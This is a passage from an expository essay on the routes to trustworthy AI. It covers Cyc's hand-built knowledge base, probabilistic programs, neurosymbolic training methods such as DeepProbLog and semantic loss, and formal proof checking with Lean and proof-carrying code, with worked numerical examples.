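According to Wolfram, Lenat at first thought the main problem was searching for correct inferences. The Cyc team spent years looking for a fast general method of reasoning in higher-order logic, which Lenat and Marcus came to think probably doesn't exist. The team got around this by separating the language in which people state knowledge from the forms in which the computer processes it. Each sentence has one official version in CycL and may have several redundant versions, each suited to a specialised reasoner.

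To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a theorem prover would have to work through a long chain of sentences, each of which places one thing inside another. Cyc has a reasoner that works out all the consequences of such chains in advance, so it can look up the answer in one step. Other reasoners in Cyc solve sets of linear equations, apply the quadratic formula or balance chemical equations. The most efficient reasoner that can make progress on a problem does so, and the process repeats until Cyc has an answer or runs out of time. Cyc had 20 of these reasoners in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

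Cyc's team often learns new reasoning shortcuts from experts. When Cyc gets the right answers too slowly, the team shows Cyc's reasoning to people who do the same task quickly and asks how they avoid so many steps.

Cyc's general theorem prover was meant to be a last resort. Lenat noticed that it had timed out on more than a million queries in a row, over decades. Around 2013 the team turned it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran slightly faster.

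So in practice Cyc gave up completeness, which seems reasonable. The effect on soundness is more worrying. People can trust a proof checker partly because it is small, whereas an error in any of Cyc's 1,100 reasoners could produce a false conclusion from true premises. In principle, the official CycL versions offer a remedy, because a small checker could expand the answer about Austin into the full chain of reasoning and verify each step. This would work only for reasoners that record enough to reconstruct the chain.

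### What Cyc cost, and what outsiders made of it

The team chose which facts to write down by looking for those that authors leave unstated. In "the horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. A team member would then generalise the fact that horses have heads as far as it stayed true by default, perhaps to "animals have heads", and add that a head belongs to one animal, stays with it for life and faces forward.

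Good generalisations save a lot of work. Cyc would need around a hundred million separate rules to know that a moose isn't a mouse, and the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common types of living thing. The team instead gave it the biological classification and one rule: assume that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other.

Even so, the project outgrew its plan. According to the University of Mannheim's *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), the original estimate was that 250,000 rules and 350 person-years would be enough. Yuxi Liu, who wrote a long history of the project in 2025, gives some of the latest figures in Liu, in *Cyc*:

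| Figures from | Person-years | Cost | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 350 | – | 250,000 |
| University of Mannheim, for June 2017 | About 1,000 | $120 million | 21 million |
| Lenat and Marcus, 2023 | 2,000 | – | Tens of millions |
| Liu, 2025 | 2,000 | $200 million | 30 million |

These figures don't fit together well, so some must be wrong or count different things. Lenat and Marcus describe a team of 50 over four decades, which comes to 2,000 person-years, but at that rate there should have been more than 1,000 person-years by 2017. Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, says that $100 million went into the first decade. If total spending was $120 million by 2017, that left $20 million for more than twenty years of work, too little to pay a team of anywhere near 50.

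Each sentence cost about $6, based on the figures for 2017. The team produced 15,000 sentences per person-year, based on Liu's figures, or one every eight minutes of working time. That is fast for sentences that somebody must generalise, check and put in the right context, so many are probably much simpler than the rules in the published examples.

A large collection of rules can still lack one it needs. A reader commenting on *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) recalls an example from a documentary of the early 1990s. Cyc's rules treated an electric shaver in someone's hand as part of that person, but also stated that people have no electrical parts, which raised the question of whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. The reasoning followed from the rules, but nobody had written a rule distinguishing holding something from having it as a part.

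Outsiders disagree about what Cyc achieved. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on it in its early years, told Stanford Magazine (*He Taught AI the Facts of Life*) that techniques rooted in Cyc, including ways to represent context and to reason at scale, have affected most people's lives. The CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic were among the organizations that asked for the project's help. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors would type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a type of heart surgery). Cyc was supposed to find suitable patients for clinical studies and clearly explain the reasoning behind each choice, step by step.

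Lenat and Marcus report another project with the clinic, in which Cyc tried to explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. In one case it connected a mutation to early osteoporosis through about ten steps, from a nearby gene to a protein and eventually to the breakdown of bone. The chain also implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of vitamin D, which researchers could look up. This is a good use of explicit reasoning because checking any intermediate claim could show that the explanation is wrong.

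Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and may never do so. According to the summary that Tsai quotes, Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc would soon begin to learn by reading, but it never did. According to the same summary, all of Cyc's known commercial uses involve standard methods that companies such as Oracle and IBM also sell, and there is no evidence that its supposed higher intelligence gave it an advantage.

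This is strong evidence against writing down common sense by hand as a route to general intelligence. It is weaker evidence about trust, since people can still check the conclusions of a narrow system. But Liu also describes Cycorp as secretive and insular, which is a problem for anyone who cites Cyc as a model of trustworthy AI. Most of what outsiders know about Cyc's audit trails comes from its builders, and nobody independent seems to have measured how often its conclusions are true.

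### Probabilistic programs

In Cyc, a rule is true by default, and the examples include no failure rate for it. A probabilistic program makes that rate explicit. It looks like an ordinary program, but some of its steps are random, and each complete run produces one possible world. The probability of a world is the probability that the program generates it. This is Nilsson's idea of weights on possible worlds, but nobody has to list the worlds in advance, and they can contain different numbers of objects.

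Suppose a radar operator wants to know how many aircraft are nearby. The program might be:

1. Create one aircraft with probability 0.7; otherwise create two.
2. For each aircraft, put a blip on the screen with probability 0.9.
3. With probability 0.1, add one false blip.

The operator sees two blips, which look alike. The program can produce this screen in three ways:

| World | Probability |
|---|---|
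| One aircraft, detected, and a false blip | 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0630 |
| Two aircraft, both detected, and no false blip | 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.2187 |
| Two aircraft, one detected, and a false blip | 0.3 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0054 |

The last row has a factor of 2 because either aircraft could be the one the radar missed. The three probabilities add up to 0.2871, and the two worlds with two aircraft account for 0.2241 of that. The probability of two aircraft is therefore 0.2241 / 0.2871 = 0.78, up from 0.3 before the operator looked at the screen. If the screen had shown only one blip, the probability would have fallen to 0.08.

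The same program can be used to answer other questions without new mathematics. For example, the probability that one of the two blips is false is (0.0630 + 0.0054) / 0.2871 = 0.24. Russell regards this generality as a main attraction of probabilistic programming languages. They can efficiently represent any probability model that another formalism can, and they come with general-purpose inference algorithms, so in principle nobody has to derive a new method for each subject.

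The simplest such algorithm runs the program many times and discards the runs that don't match the evidence. Of 10,000 runs, about 2,871 would produce two blips, and about 2,241 of those would have two aircraft. That fraction would usually be within 0.02 of the exact answer. This method works poorly when the evidence is detailed, because almost no runs match it. Other algorithms start with a world that does match and repeatedly make small random changes, such as adding an aircraft or treating a real blip as a false one. The rules for these changes ensure that, in the long run, the algorithm visits each world in proportion to its probability. It can be hard to tell whether the algorithm has run for long enough, so its estimate may be poor even though the program defines the correct answer exactly.

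### Monitoring nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions, and its monitors look for them partly by recording vibrations in the ground. They face a larger version of the radar problem. Nobody knows how many earthquakes and explosions there were on a given day, stations miss some of them, and local noise produces false detections. Russell reports that the treaty's new monitoring system began as a probabilistic program that took a few minutes to write. When it runs, the program may construct representations with hundreds of thousands of random variables, because each hypothetical event has its own location, time and size, as well as a possible signal at each station.

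Comparing the program's few minutes with Cyc's 2,000 person-years makes the program look better than it should, because it covers one narrow subject and relies on decades of earlier research into how vibrations travel through the Earth. There is no comparable body of equations for common sense.

In the modular systems that Russell favours, deep learning would handle perception. He gave Waymo's self-driving cars as an example in 2022. In the radar case, a neural network could turn the raw signal into blips, and the program would treat each blip as evidence that may be wrong. Engineers would have to measure how often the network misses aircraft and how often it reports ones that don't exist, because the program needs those rates and its answer can depend on them heavily. If the true probability of a false blip is 0.3 instead of 0.1, perhaps because of bad weather, the probability that two blips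 mean two aircraft is 0.50, not 0.78. The operator couldn't tell from the calculation that the rate was wrong.

### Expressiveness and tractability

In both designs, the more the language can express, the harder it is for a computer to work out what follows from statements in it.

| Language | What it can express | What a computer can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | Combinations of a fixed list of basic sentences | An answer to every question, though perhaps not in a practical amount of time |
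| First-order logic | Objects, relations, "every" and "some" | A proof if there is one; possibly an endless search if there isn't |
| Higher-order logic | Statements about all properties and relations | No sound method can derive everything that the premises entail |

In propositional logic, entailment can be checked by testing satisfiability, which means determining whether some interpretation makes a formula true. A set of premises entails "shutdown" exactly when no interpretation makes the premises and "no shutdown" true together. Every known method takes exponential time on some formulas, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this. Engineers can still verify chips this way because the formulas that describe real designs tend to be much easier to solve than the hardest ones.

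No procedure can determine in every case whether one first-order sentence follows from others, however much computers improve. First-order sentences can describe how any computer program works, so such a procedure could also determine whether any given program eventually stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. For higher-order logic, a result that goes back to Kurt Gödel shows that no reasoner can derive everything that follows, assuming "every property" means all properties. Cyc's designers therefore could not have made its reasoner complete through better engineering.

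Most developers restrict the language instead. Russell notes that Google's Knowledge Graph held 500 billion facts about five billion entities in May 2020, over 16,000 times as many sentences as Liu counts in Cyc, and that Google used it to answer more than a third of search queries directly. But a fact in a knowledge graph typically relates two things, such as a city and its country, and can't express that every Swede has a mother. Lenat and Marcus dismiss such notations as "baby-talk". They may be right that a general AI needs a more expressive language, though only the restricted kind has reached billions of people.

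Exact probabilistic inference is at least as hard as deciding satisfiability. Suppose a formula contains thirty basic sentences, each independently true with probability 1/2. The formula's probability is the number of interpretations that make it true, divided by 2^30. This probability is zero exactly when no interpretation makes the formula true, so a program that computes it also determines whether the formula is satisfiable. Researchers believe exact inference is considerably harder than satisfiability, because it requires counting the interpretations that make a formula true and not just finding one. Probabilistic programs can also create objects without limit, so inference can involve endless searches, as in first-order logic.

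Structure makes many practical cases manageable, such as the 60 independent clusters that cut Grosof's distribution over 600 formulas from 2^600 numbers to 61,440. The clusters don't have to be completely independent. If they describe parts of the chemical plant that affect each other only through a power failure, each cluster needs one table for when the power is on and another for when it is off. That makes 122,880 numbers, plus one for the probability of a power failure. But the saving shrinks quickly as the number of shared causes grows. With twenty shared causes, each affecting every cluster, the total is 2^20 × 61,440, or about 64 billion.

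Grosof also proposes limiting the reasoning itself. One technique, HiLog, translates higher-order statements into first-order ones. Another, which he calls restraint, gives a sentence the truth value "undefined" when working out its truth isn't worth the effort. This avoids presenting a guess as an answer and limits computing time. But the plant's engineers must decide in advance what the controller should do when "the pressure is safe" is undefined.

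## Training neural networks together with logic

When engineers connect a neural network to a probabilistic program, as in the radar example, they can train the network first and measure its error rates afterwards. Neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning, often train the network through the logic instead. The system uses logical rules to derive what the network's outputs imply, compares the result with a known answer, and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. If this works, the network learns symbols that fit the rules, and people can inspect every step after perception.

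### The case for combining them

The RAIL principles of Chiatti and colleagues are an attempt to put the case for such systems in general terms. The name stands for reasoning, assurances, interfacing and learning, and each principle is a scale on which designers can place a system:

| Principle | One end of the scale | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Implicit, by similarity between learned patterns | Formal inference |
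| Assurances | Training ignores the requirements, so others must test for them | The design itself guarantees the requirements |
| Interfacing | Hidden numbers that people can't read or edit | Symbols with an unambiguous meaning |
| Learning | Fixed knowledge and no learning | Learning that also revises the knowledge |

A set of rules can't recognise a valve in a camera image, and a network that learns only from data has no obvious place for an engineer to enter the rule that the pump and the drain valve must never run together. A combined system can do both, and it should need less data because it doesn't have to learn the rule from examples. Chiatti and colleagues point out that scientists already do something similar when they build physical laws into networks. Some of these networks, for example, are built to respect rotation, so they don't have to learn that a turned object is still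 the same object. Companies also surround their networks with handwritten code that enforces rules. This works well enough to sell products, but the code is brittle, and the survey proposes replacing some of it with logic used during training.

This picture is attractive, but it is more a conceptual outline than evidence. Chiatti and colleagues concede that their treatment is only qualitative and that the scales still need formal definitions and metrics. Several of them also helped develop the methods they recommend. Whether joint training meets the requirements of the argument for formal semantics depends on how the methods work.

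### What a neurosymbolic system computes

There are dozens of these systems, and for a long time they had no common definition. De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, propose that they all compute a quantity of this form:

F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) · b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

Here φ is a sentence and ω is an interpretation. The logic function l selects interpretations, usually by giving 1 to those in which φ is true and 0 to the rest. The belief function b gives each interpretation a weight, typically from a neural network. The integral adds up the product of l and b over all interpretations, and m determines how much each region of interpretations counts. When there are finitely many interpretations, the integral is an ordinary sum.

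In De Smet and De Raedt's example, a network looks at a camera image from a mathematics department and outputs probabilities for "happy", "coffee" and "publication". The logical sentence is "if happy, then coffee or publication". It is false in only one of the eight interpretations, where "happy" is true and both "coffee" and "publication" are false. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 and we treat them as independent, that interpretation has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. The weights of the other seven add up to 0.64, which is the probability of the sentence. Nilsson computed the probability of a sentence this way, and researchers now call the method weighted model counting.

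De Smet and De Raedt fit 26 systems into their scheme by varying the language, the logic function and the belief function. Their definition covers inference but not learning. It also includes systems in which a neural network computes the semantics, and they acknowledge that this raises the question of what counts as really symbolic. Calling a system neurosymbolic therefore doesn't establish that its symbols have truth conditions.

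### What it means for a network to encode a theory

Some researchers want the network itself to embody a set of sentences, or theory, rather than just be connected to a logic. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) sets out what this would mean. One of its small networks, with the letters replaced by parts of the chemical plant, is meant to encode three sentences: "if alarm then shutdown", "if button then shutdown" and "alarm". It has one unit each for alarm, button and shutdown, and a hidden unit in between. Every unit is either on or off.

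The network can start in a state that makes no sense, with the alarm and hidden unit off and the button and shutdown on. At every update, the weights switch the alarm on and the button off. The hidden unit comes on if the alarm or the button was on one step earlier, and the shutdown unit copies the hidden unit's value from one step earlier. After two updates, the alarm, hidden unit and shutdown are on, the button is off, and the state stops changing. Read as an interpretation, this final state makes all three sentences true.

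Odense and d'Avila Garcez generalise this. They choose a map from the states of the network to interpretations, look at the states to which the network converges, and combine the corresponding interpretations. The network satisfies the theory if all of these interpretations make it true. It encodes the theory in full if the theory also entails every sentence that is true in all of them. The network doesn't have to settle in a single state. In another of their examples, the theory is that A and B have the same truth value, and a network with two units alternates forever between "both true" and "both false", the two interpretations that the theory allows.

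Under the ordinary definition of entailment, the plant network satisfies its theory but doesn't fully encode it. The three sentences leave open whether anyone has pressed the button, whereas the network settles on "no". The network fully encodes the theory only under the convention of logic programming, where anything the rules can't derive counts as false. Engineers would need to know which convention applies before using the button unit to tell whether anyone has pressed the button.

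The definition also depends heavily on the map from network states to interpretations. If any map is allowed, a network with a single stable state encodes every consistent theory, because someone can declare that the state stands for the right interpretations. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this to Hilary Putnam's argument that every physical system implements every automaton if we can pair their states however we like. They therefore want maps that preserve some structure. In the most common one, each unit stands for one basic sentence, but then no finite network can cover infinitely many objects. A more flexible map uses the pattern across some units to pick out an object and other units to represent what is true of it.

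This bears on the claim that learned representations have no semantics. A designer can give a network's states truth conditions by choosing a sensible map, and can sometimes prove that the network's behaviour agrees with the theory under that map. But somebody chose the plant network's weights to fit the map. If the weights come from training, someone still has to show that they fit it.

### How a sum teaches a network to read digits

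Training a neural network relies on the gradient, which lists how quickly the error rises or falls as each weight changes. Logic with only "true" and "false" provides no useful gradient, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the truth value the same and occasionally flips it. Probabilities solve this problem because they change gradually as the weights change.

DeepProbLog is probably the clearest example, and Grosof uses it to show prospective CLARA bidders that learning and automated reasoning can be combined. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019) extends an existing probabilistic logic language so that neural networks can supply its probabilities. In the best-known task, the system learns to add two handwritten digits from examples that each contain two images and their sum, without labels for the individual digits.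 One line of the two-line program uses a network to give each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9, and the other defines the sum of two images as the sum of their digits.

Suppose the network thinks that the first image is a 3 with probability 0.9 or a 5 with probability 0.1, and that the second is a 4 with probability 0.8 or a 2 with probability 0.2. There are four possible worlds:

| First digit | Second digit | Sum | Probability |
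|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 |

The sum is 7 in two of them, so the probability of 7 is 0.74. If the label is 7, the loss (the number that training minimizes) is −ln 0.74 = 0.30. It would be zero if the system gave 7 a probability of 1.

The gradient then reaches the network's weights by the chain rule, which multiplies three rates of change:

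1. The loss changes with the probability of 7 at a rate of −1/0.74 = −1.35.
2. The probability of 7 changes with the probability that the first digit is a 3 at a rate of 0.8, because a 3 gives the right sum only with a 4. For a 5 the rate is 0.2.
3. Each digit's probability changes with each weight at a rate that the network computes in the usual way.

The logic in effect turns a label for the sum into a tentative label for each digit. Given that the sum is 7, the probability that the first digit is a 3 is 0.72 / 0.74 = 0.97, so training pushes the network's estimate from 0.9 towards 0.97.

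That label may be wrong. If the images actually show a 5 and a 2, the update makes the network worse, and other examples have to correct it. Sums of 0 and 18 are particularly helpful because only one pair of digits gives each. In some tasks, nothing corrects the mistake. When Manhaeve and colleagues replaced the written sum with a third image, the network learned to read every image as a 0, which is consistent with addition because 0 + 0 = 0. They prevented this by adding a term to the loss that penalised giving the same answer every time.

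For the original task, they compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that takes both images and outputs the sum:

| Training examples | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% correct | 97.2% correct |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The last figure is unreliable because accuracy varied by about 25 percentage points between runs. The ordinary network has to learn a hundred combinations of digits, whereas DeepProbLog's network only has to recognise ten digits. DeepProbLog's trained network also scored 93.4% in a program for adding two-digit numbers, without further training. The ordinary network scored 60.9% after training on 15,000 examples of that task.

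DeepProbLog also stayed accurate when many labels were wrong. When Manhaeve and colleagues replaced 60% of the sums with random ones, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 52.7% and DeepProbLog's only to 92.9%. They then added a rule stating that an unknown fraction of the labels is random. With this rule, the system estimated the fraction at 0.618 and reached 94.1% accuracy.

DeepProbLog had an advantage in all these comparisons because it started with the rules of addition, which the other network had to discover. Using such knowledge is the point of the method, and the results are good evidence that it can replace data when someone can write it down in a line or two. But we can learn little from them about perception tasks where nobody knows the rule, or about today's large models, which can already add.

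### Why counting worlds is expensive

Computing a probability by replacing "and" with multiplication and "or" with addition can give the wrong answer. In another of Manhaeve and colleagues' examples, a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) sets off an alarm, and Mary calls if she hears it (0.5). Adding 0.1 and 0.2 double-counts the worlds with both events. The probability of an alarm is 0.28, not 0.3, so the probability that Mary calls is 0.14.

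DeepProbLog selects the parts of the program relevant to the question, turns them into a formula, and compiles the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The compiler arranges the circuit so that the alternatives at each addition are mutually exclusive. Computing the probability and its gradient then takes one forward and one backward pass through the circuit.

Compilation takes most of the time. For digit addition, preparation took 0.01 seconds per example and the remaining steps took 0.002 seconds. For a simplified poker game with a larger program, the times were 1.3 and 0.05 seconds. The system can reuse a circuit when two questions have the same structure, so digit addition needs only 19 circuits, one for each possible sum.

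How well this scales depends on the formula. Up to ten billion pairs of ten-digit numbers have the same sum, which is too many to list. But a circuit could add column by column, with only 200 combinations of two digits and a carry in each column. Other formulas have no small circuit of this kind, which is the same difficulty that exact probabilistic inference faces in general.

### Semantic loss

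DeepProbLog uses logic to answer questions, whereas *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) uses it only to train the network. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network's outputs satisfy a constraint.

Suppose a network sorts images into three classes and gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which the method treats as independent. The constraint is that exactly one class is correct. Three interpretations satisfy it:

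- Only the first class: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504
- Only the second class: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054
- Only the third class: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The constraint therefore holds with probability 0.582, and the loss is −ln 0.582 = 0.54. Calculating the loss doesn't require the correct class, so the network can learn from unlabelled images. The paper reports that networks trained on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones performed at or near the state of the art of the time on three standard image collections.

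In this example, the semantic loss raises the 0.7 and lowers the 0.2 and the 0.1. This makes the network more confident in the class it already rates most likely, which helps if that class is usually right. If the image belongs to the second class, the loss makes the mistake worse. A network that assigned probability 1 to the wrong class would have a semantic loss of zero, because the constraint only requires that there be exactly one class.

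### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic gives each sentence a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and computes the degree of a complex sentence directly from the degrees of its parts, without counting worlds. In De Smet and De Raedt's terms, the belief function puts all its weight on a single fuzzy interpretation, so there is no sum over interpretations to compute. Logic Tensor Networks, a prominent example, represent the objects and relations of first-order logic as arrays of numbers and train these to make the sentences as true as possible.

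Fuzzy logic is fast to compute, but it breaks some laws of logic. In the product version, if A and B have degrees of truth a and b, then "not A" has degree 1 − a, "A and B" has degree ab, and "A or B" has degree a + b − ab. If A has degree 0.5, "A or not A" has degree 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. In probability theory, "A or not A" has probability 1 even when A has probability 0.5, because one of the two is true in every possible world.

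A better definition of "or" can't fix everything. When A has degree 0.5, so does "not A", so any rule that uses only the degrees must give "A or A" and "A or not A" the same degree. Ordinary logic requires "A or A" to be exactly as true as A, and "A or not A" to be completely true. The Łukasiewicz version, for instance, adds the degrees and caps the sum at 1, which gives the right result for "A or not A" but makes "A or A" completely true as well. Under this version, De Smet and De Raedt's academics can be completely happy with half a coffee and half a publication.

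The choice of connective also determines which parts of the network learn. Suppose training tries to make "A or B" truer when A has degree 0.6 and B has degree 0.3:

| Version of "or" | Degree of "A or B" | Gain per unit increase in A | Gain per unit increase in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0.72 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If "or" is computed as the maximum, training changes only the part that is already truer. The Łukasiewicz version treats both parts equally, but its "and" can fall to 0 when a theory has many sentences, even if each is nearly true. It adds up how far each sentence falls short of 1 and subtracts the total from 1, stopping at 0. If a theory has a hundred sentences and each has degree 0.98, the shortfalls add up to 2, so the theory has degree 0. A small improvement in any sentence leaves it at 0, so the gradient is zero and the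 network learns nothing from a theory it almost satisfies. The product version multiplies the degrees, which gives 0.98^100 ≈ 0.13 and a nonzero gradient.

A further problem is that training can raise the degree of a conditional rule by making its condition less true. With the product version, "if alarm then shutdown" has degree 1 − a + ab, where a and b are the degrees of "alarm" and "shutdown". If these are 0.9 and 0.3, the rule has degree 0.37. Training can raise this by increasing b, at a rate of 0.9, or by decreasing a, at a rate of 0.7. So the network learns partly to order a shutdown and partly to stop recognising alarms. Semantic loss has the same problem, because under independence the probability of the rule follows the same formula. More generally, product logic and independent probabilities agree whenever each basic sentence occurs only once in a formula.

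### Two lights that must not both be on

DeepProbLog and the usual versions of semantic loss assume that a network's outputs are independent given the input. The network then needs only one probability for each basic sentence instead of one for each possible world. Grosof's independent clusters reduce the number of probabilities in a similar way.

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, show what this costs with a traffic light whose red and green lights must not both be on. If a network gives each light a probability of 0.5, independence puts 0.25 on the forbidden state. The probability of the forbidden state is the product of the two probabilities, so it is zero only if one of them is zero. A network that reduces the semantic loss as far as possible must therefore become certain that one particular light is off, even if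 the image gives no reason to choose. It can't express the sensible belief that exactly one light is on and that either is equally likely.

Van Krieken and colleagues prove that this happens in general. An independent distribution has the lowest possible semantic loss only if it assigns probability 0 or 1 to enough basic sentences that their truth values alone guarantee the constraint. For the lights, assigning probability 0 to red being on is enough, but digit addition requires assigning probability 1 to a single value for each digit.

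This also makes learning harder. Suppose a network reads a pair of images with the sum 7 as 3 and 4, but the digits are actually 5 and 2. Halfway between the two readings, it gives equal probabilities to 3 and 5 for the first image, and to 4 and 2 for the second. The probability that the sum is 7 is then 0.5, so the loss has risen from 0 to 0.69. The loss therefore has to rise before the network can reach the correct reading. A network that could assign probabilities to pairs of digits could shift probability gradually from "3 and 4" to "5 and 2" while keeping the probability of 7 at 1.

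Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) dispute the practical importance of this in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, arguing that van Krieken and colleagues used a truncated loss. The semantic loss as originally derived also uses negative examples, which violate the constraint. The two researchers represented a traffic light with handwritten digits, using 1 for on and 0 for off, and trained DeepProbLog on 3,200 examples, including many with both lights on. They observed no bias towards certainty that one light was off.

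They did observe such a bias in a network that assigned probabilities to all four states without assuming independence. The only training signal was whether a pair of images was allowed. For every allowed pair, whichever lights were on, the network gave most of the probability to the same one of the three allowed states. An earlier theorem predicts this for simple networks, where training favours whichever acceptable answer starts with the higher probability. So dropping the independence assumption isn't enough to prevent arbitrary choices.

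Both sides seem to be right about different situations. In the experiment, each image clearly showed whether its light was on, so certainty was the correct result, and the negative examples helped the network find it. Van Krieken and colleagues are concerned with ambiguous inputs, such as lights behind fog, and negative examples don't change which beliefs an independent distribution can represent. Negative examples may also be hard to collect, since a camera pointed at a working traffic light will never record both lights on.

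One remedy is to have the network predict one light at a time. It could give red a probability of 0.5 and then make the probability of green depend on the result: 0 if red is on and 1 if it is off. This puts half the weight on each light alone and none on the forbidden state. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025), by van Krieken, Minervini and others, builds on diffusion models, which also produce an output over several steps, so later choices can depend on earlier ones. However, the probability of a constraint then depends on all the routes by which the model could reach each output. This makes exact counting difficult, so such models generally have to rely on sampling.

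### Penalties and hard constraints

Semantic loss and fuzzy logic penalize a network for violating logical constraints during training, but they don't guarantee that it will satisfy them. A network with an average semantic loss of 0.01 on its training data still puts about 1% of its probability on forbidden outputs there, on average, and it could do much worse on an unusual input. Penalties may still make a network more accurate, but they don't provide the assurance that the argument for formal semantics requires.

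The alternative is a final layer that gives forbidden outputs zero probability. A simple version rescales the other probabilities to add up to 1. If each light has a 0.5 probability of being on, the layer removes the 0.25 probability of both lights being on and divides the other three probabilities by 0.75, which leaves a third for each. The system then cannot turn on both lights, whatever its input or weights.

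The layer also reduces the independence problem. If the network gives each light a probability of 0.99, almost all the weight falls on the forbidden state. After the layer removes that state, "only red" and "only green" each have a probability of 0.4975, and "neither" has 0.005. The network can thus represent uncertainty about which light is on, but its output of 0.99 is no longer the probability that a given light is on.

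The layer divides by the weighted model count, so the system has to compute that count for every decision, whereas a penalty requires no computation after training. Semantic probabilistic layers, which De Smet and De Raedt discuss, keep this manageable by building the network's distribution as a circuit whose structure matches that of the constraint. Chiatti and colleagues mention a more familiar use of hard constraints, in which algorithms force language models to follow a grammar. These algorithms can guarantee that every output is, for example, a well-formed database query, but not that it is the query the user wanted.

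Hard constraints are much better suited to actions than to perception. A traffic engineer wants a layer that never turns on red and green together when the outputs are commands to a traffic light. But if the outputs describe what a camera sees, the same layer prevents the system from reporting a broken light that shows both. Chiatti and colleagues make a similar point about networks with built-in physical laws, whose assurances can fail if the assumed law is wrong. Even for commands, the guarantee covers only the symbols "red" and "green", so someone still has to check that the wires lead to the right lamps.

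## Unrestricted models with formally checked outputs

A layer that blocks forbidden outputs can enforce simple rules, such as never turning on two lights together. A separate proof checker can enforce much more complicated requirements. The network can then produce its output by any means, as long as it also produces a proof that the output meets the requirement. The checker accepts or rejects the proof, so a bad guess wastes only the time needed to reject it. Only the output, the requirement and the proof need formal semantics.

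### Finding and checking

This approach relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Finding an interpretation that makes a formula with thirty basic sentences true may require searching through a billion interpretations, but confirming one that works takes a single evaluation. Similarly, the time needed to check a proof depends on the proof's contents, not on how many failed attempts came before it. The proof can therefore be found by analogy, guesswork or luck without making the checked result less reliable.

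OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion, gives a rough idea of how much longer it can take to develop a solution than to check it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Much of that 17 hours probably went into translating the argument into a formal language, so the checking may have been much quicker.

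Some truths have no short proof. A proof that no interpretation makes a formula true has to rule out every interpretation, and sometimes nobody knows a shortcut. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a computer to settle a question about Pythagorean triples, and the proof took up about 200 terabytes. A checker also can't distinguish a false claim from a true one that the network failed to prove.

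### The de Bruijn criterion

In the late 1960s the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check them. The de Bruijn criterion, named after him, requires proof software to produce complete proofs that a small, simple program can check. The software that finds the proofs can then be large and unreliable, because the checker will reject any faulty proofs. A bug in the software may still cause it to miss a proof. Because the checker is simple, a sceptic can also write a second one.

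Most of the AI systems in this field use the proof language Lean, which has a small proof checker called the kernel. One project on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, accepts contributions from any AI agent. The kernel re-verifies every proof, and the organisers argue that this prevents even a hostile agent from corrupting the library.

Someone who relies on a Lean proof must still trust several things:

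- The statement. A person has to read it, along with the definitions it uses, and decide whether it means what they intended.
- The axioms. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard ones, but a file can add others, including false ones. The word "sorry" also makes Lean accept a claim without proof, with a warning.
- The kernel and the logic it implements.
- The compiler, operating system and hardware that run the kernel.
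- The path to the kernel. A Lean file can run programs of its own while Lean processes it, and a malicious one could try to slip in a claim that the kernel never saw. Careful users therefore check the finished proof again in a separate process.

This list is short compared with a neural network's billions of weights, and all but the first item stay much the same from one proof to the next.

### Proof-carrying code

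George Necula applied the same idea to software in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). He wanted a computer to be able to run a program from a stranger safely. It works like this:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program must never write outside its own block of memory.
2. The supplier sends a program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's computer works out from the program a formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
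4. A small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula. The program can then run without further safety checks.

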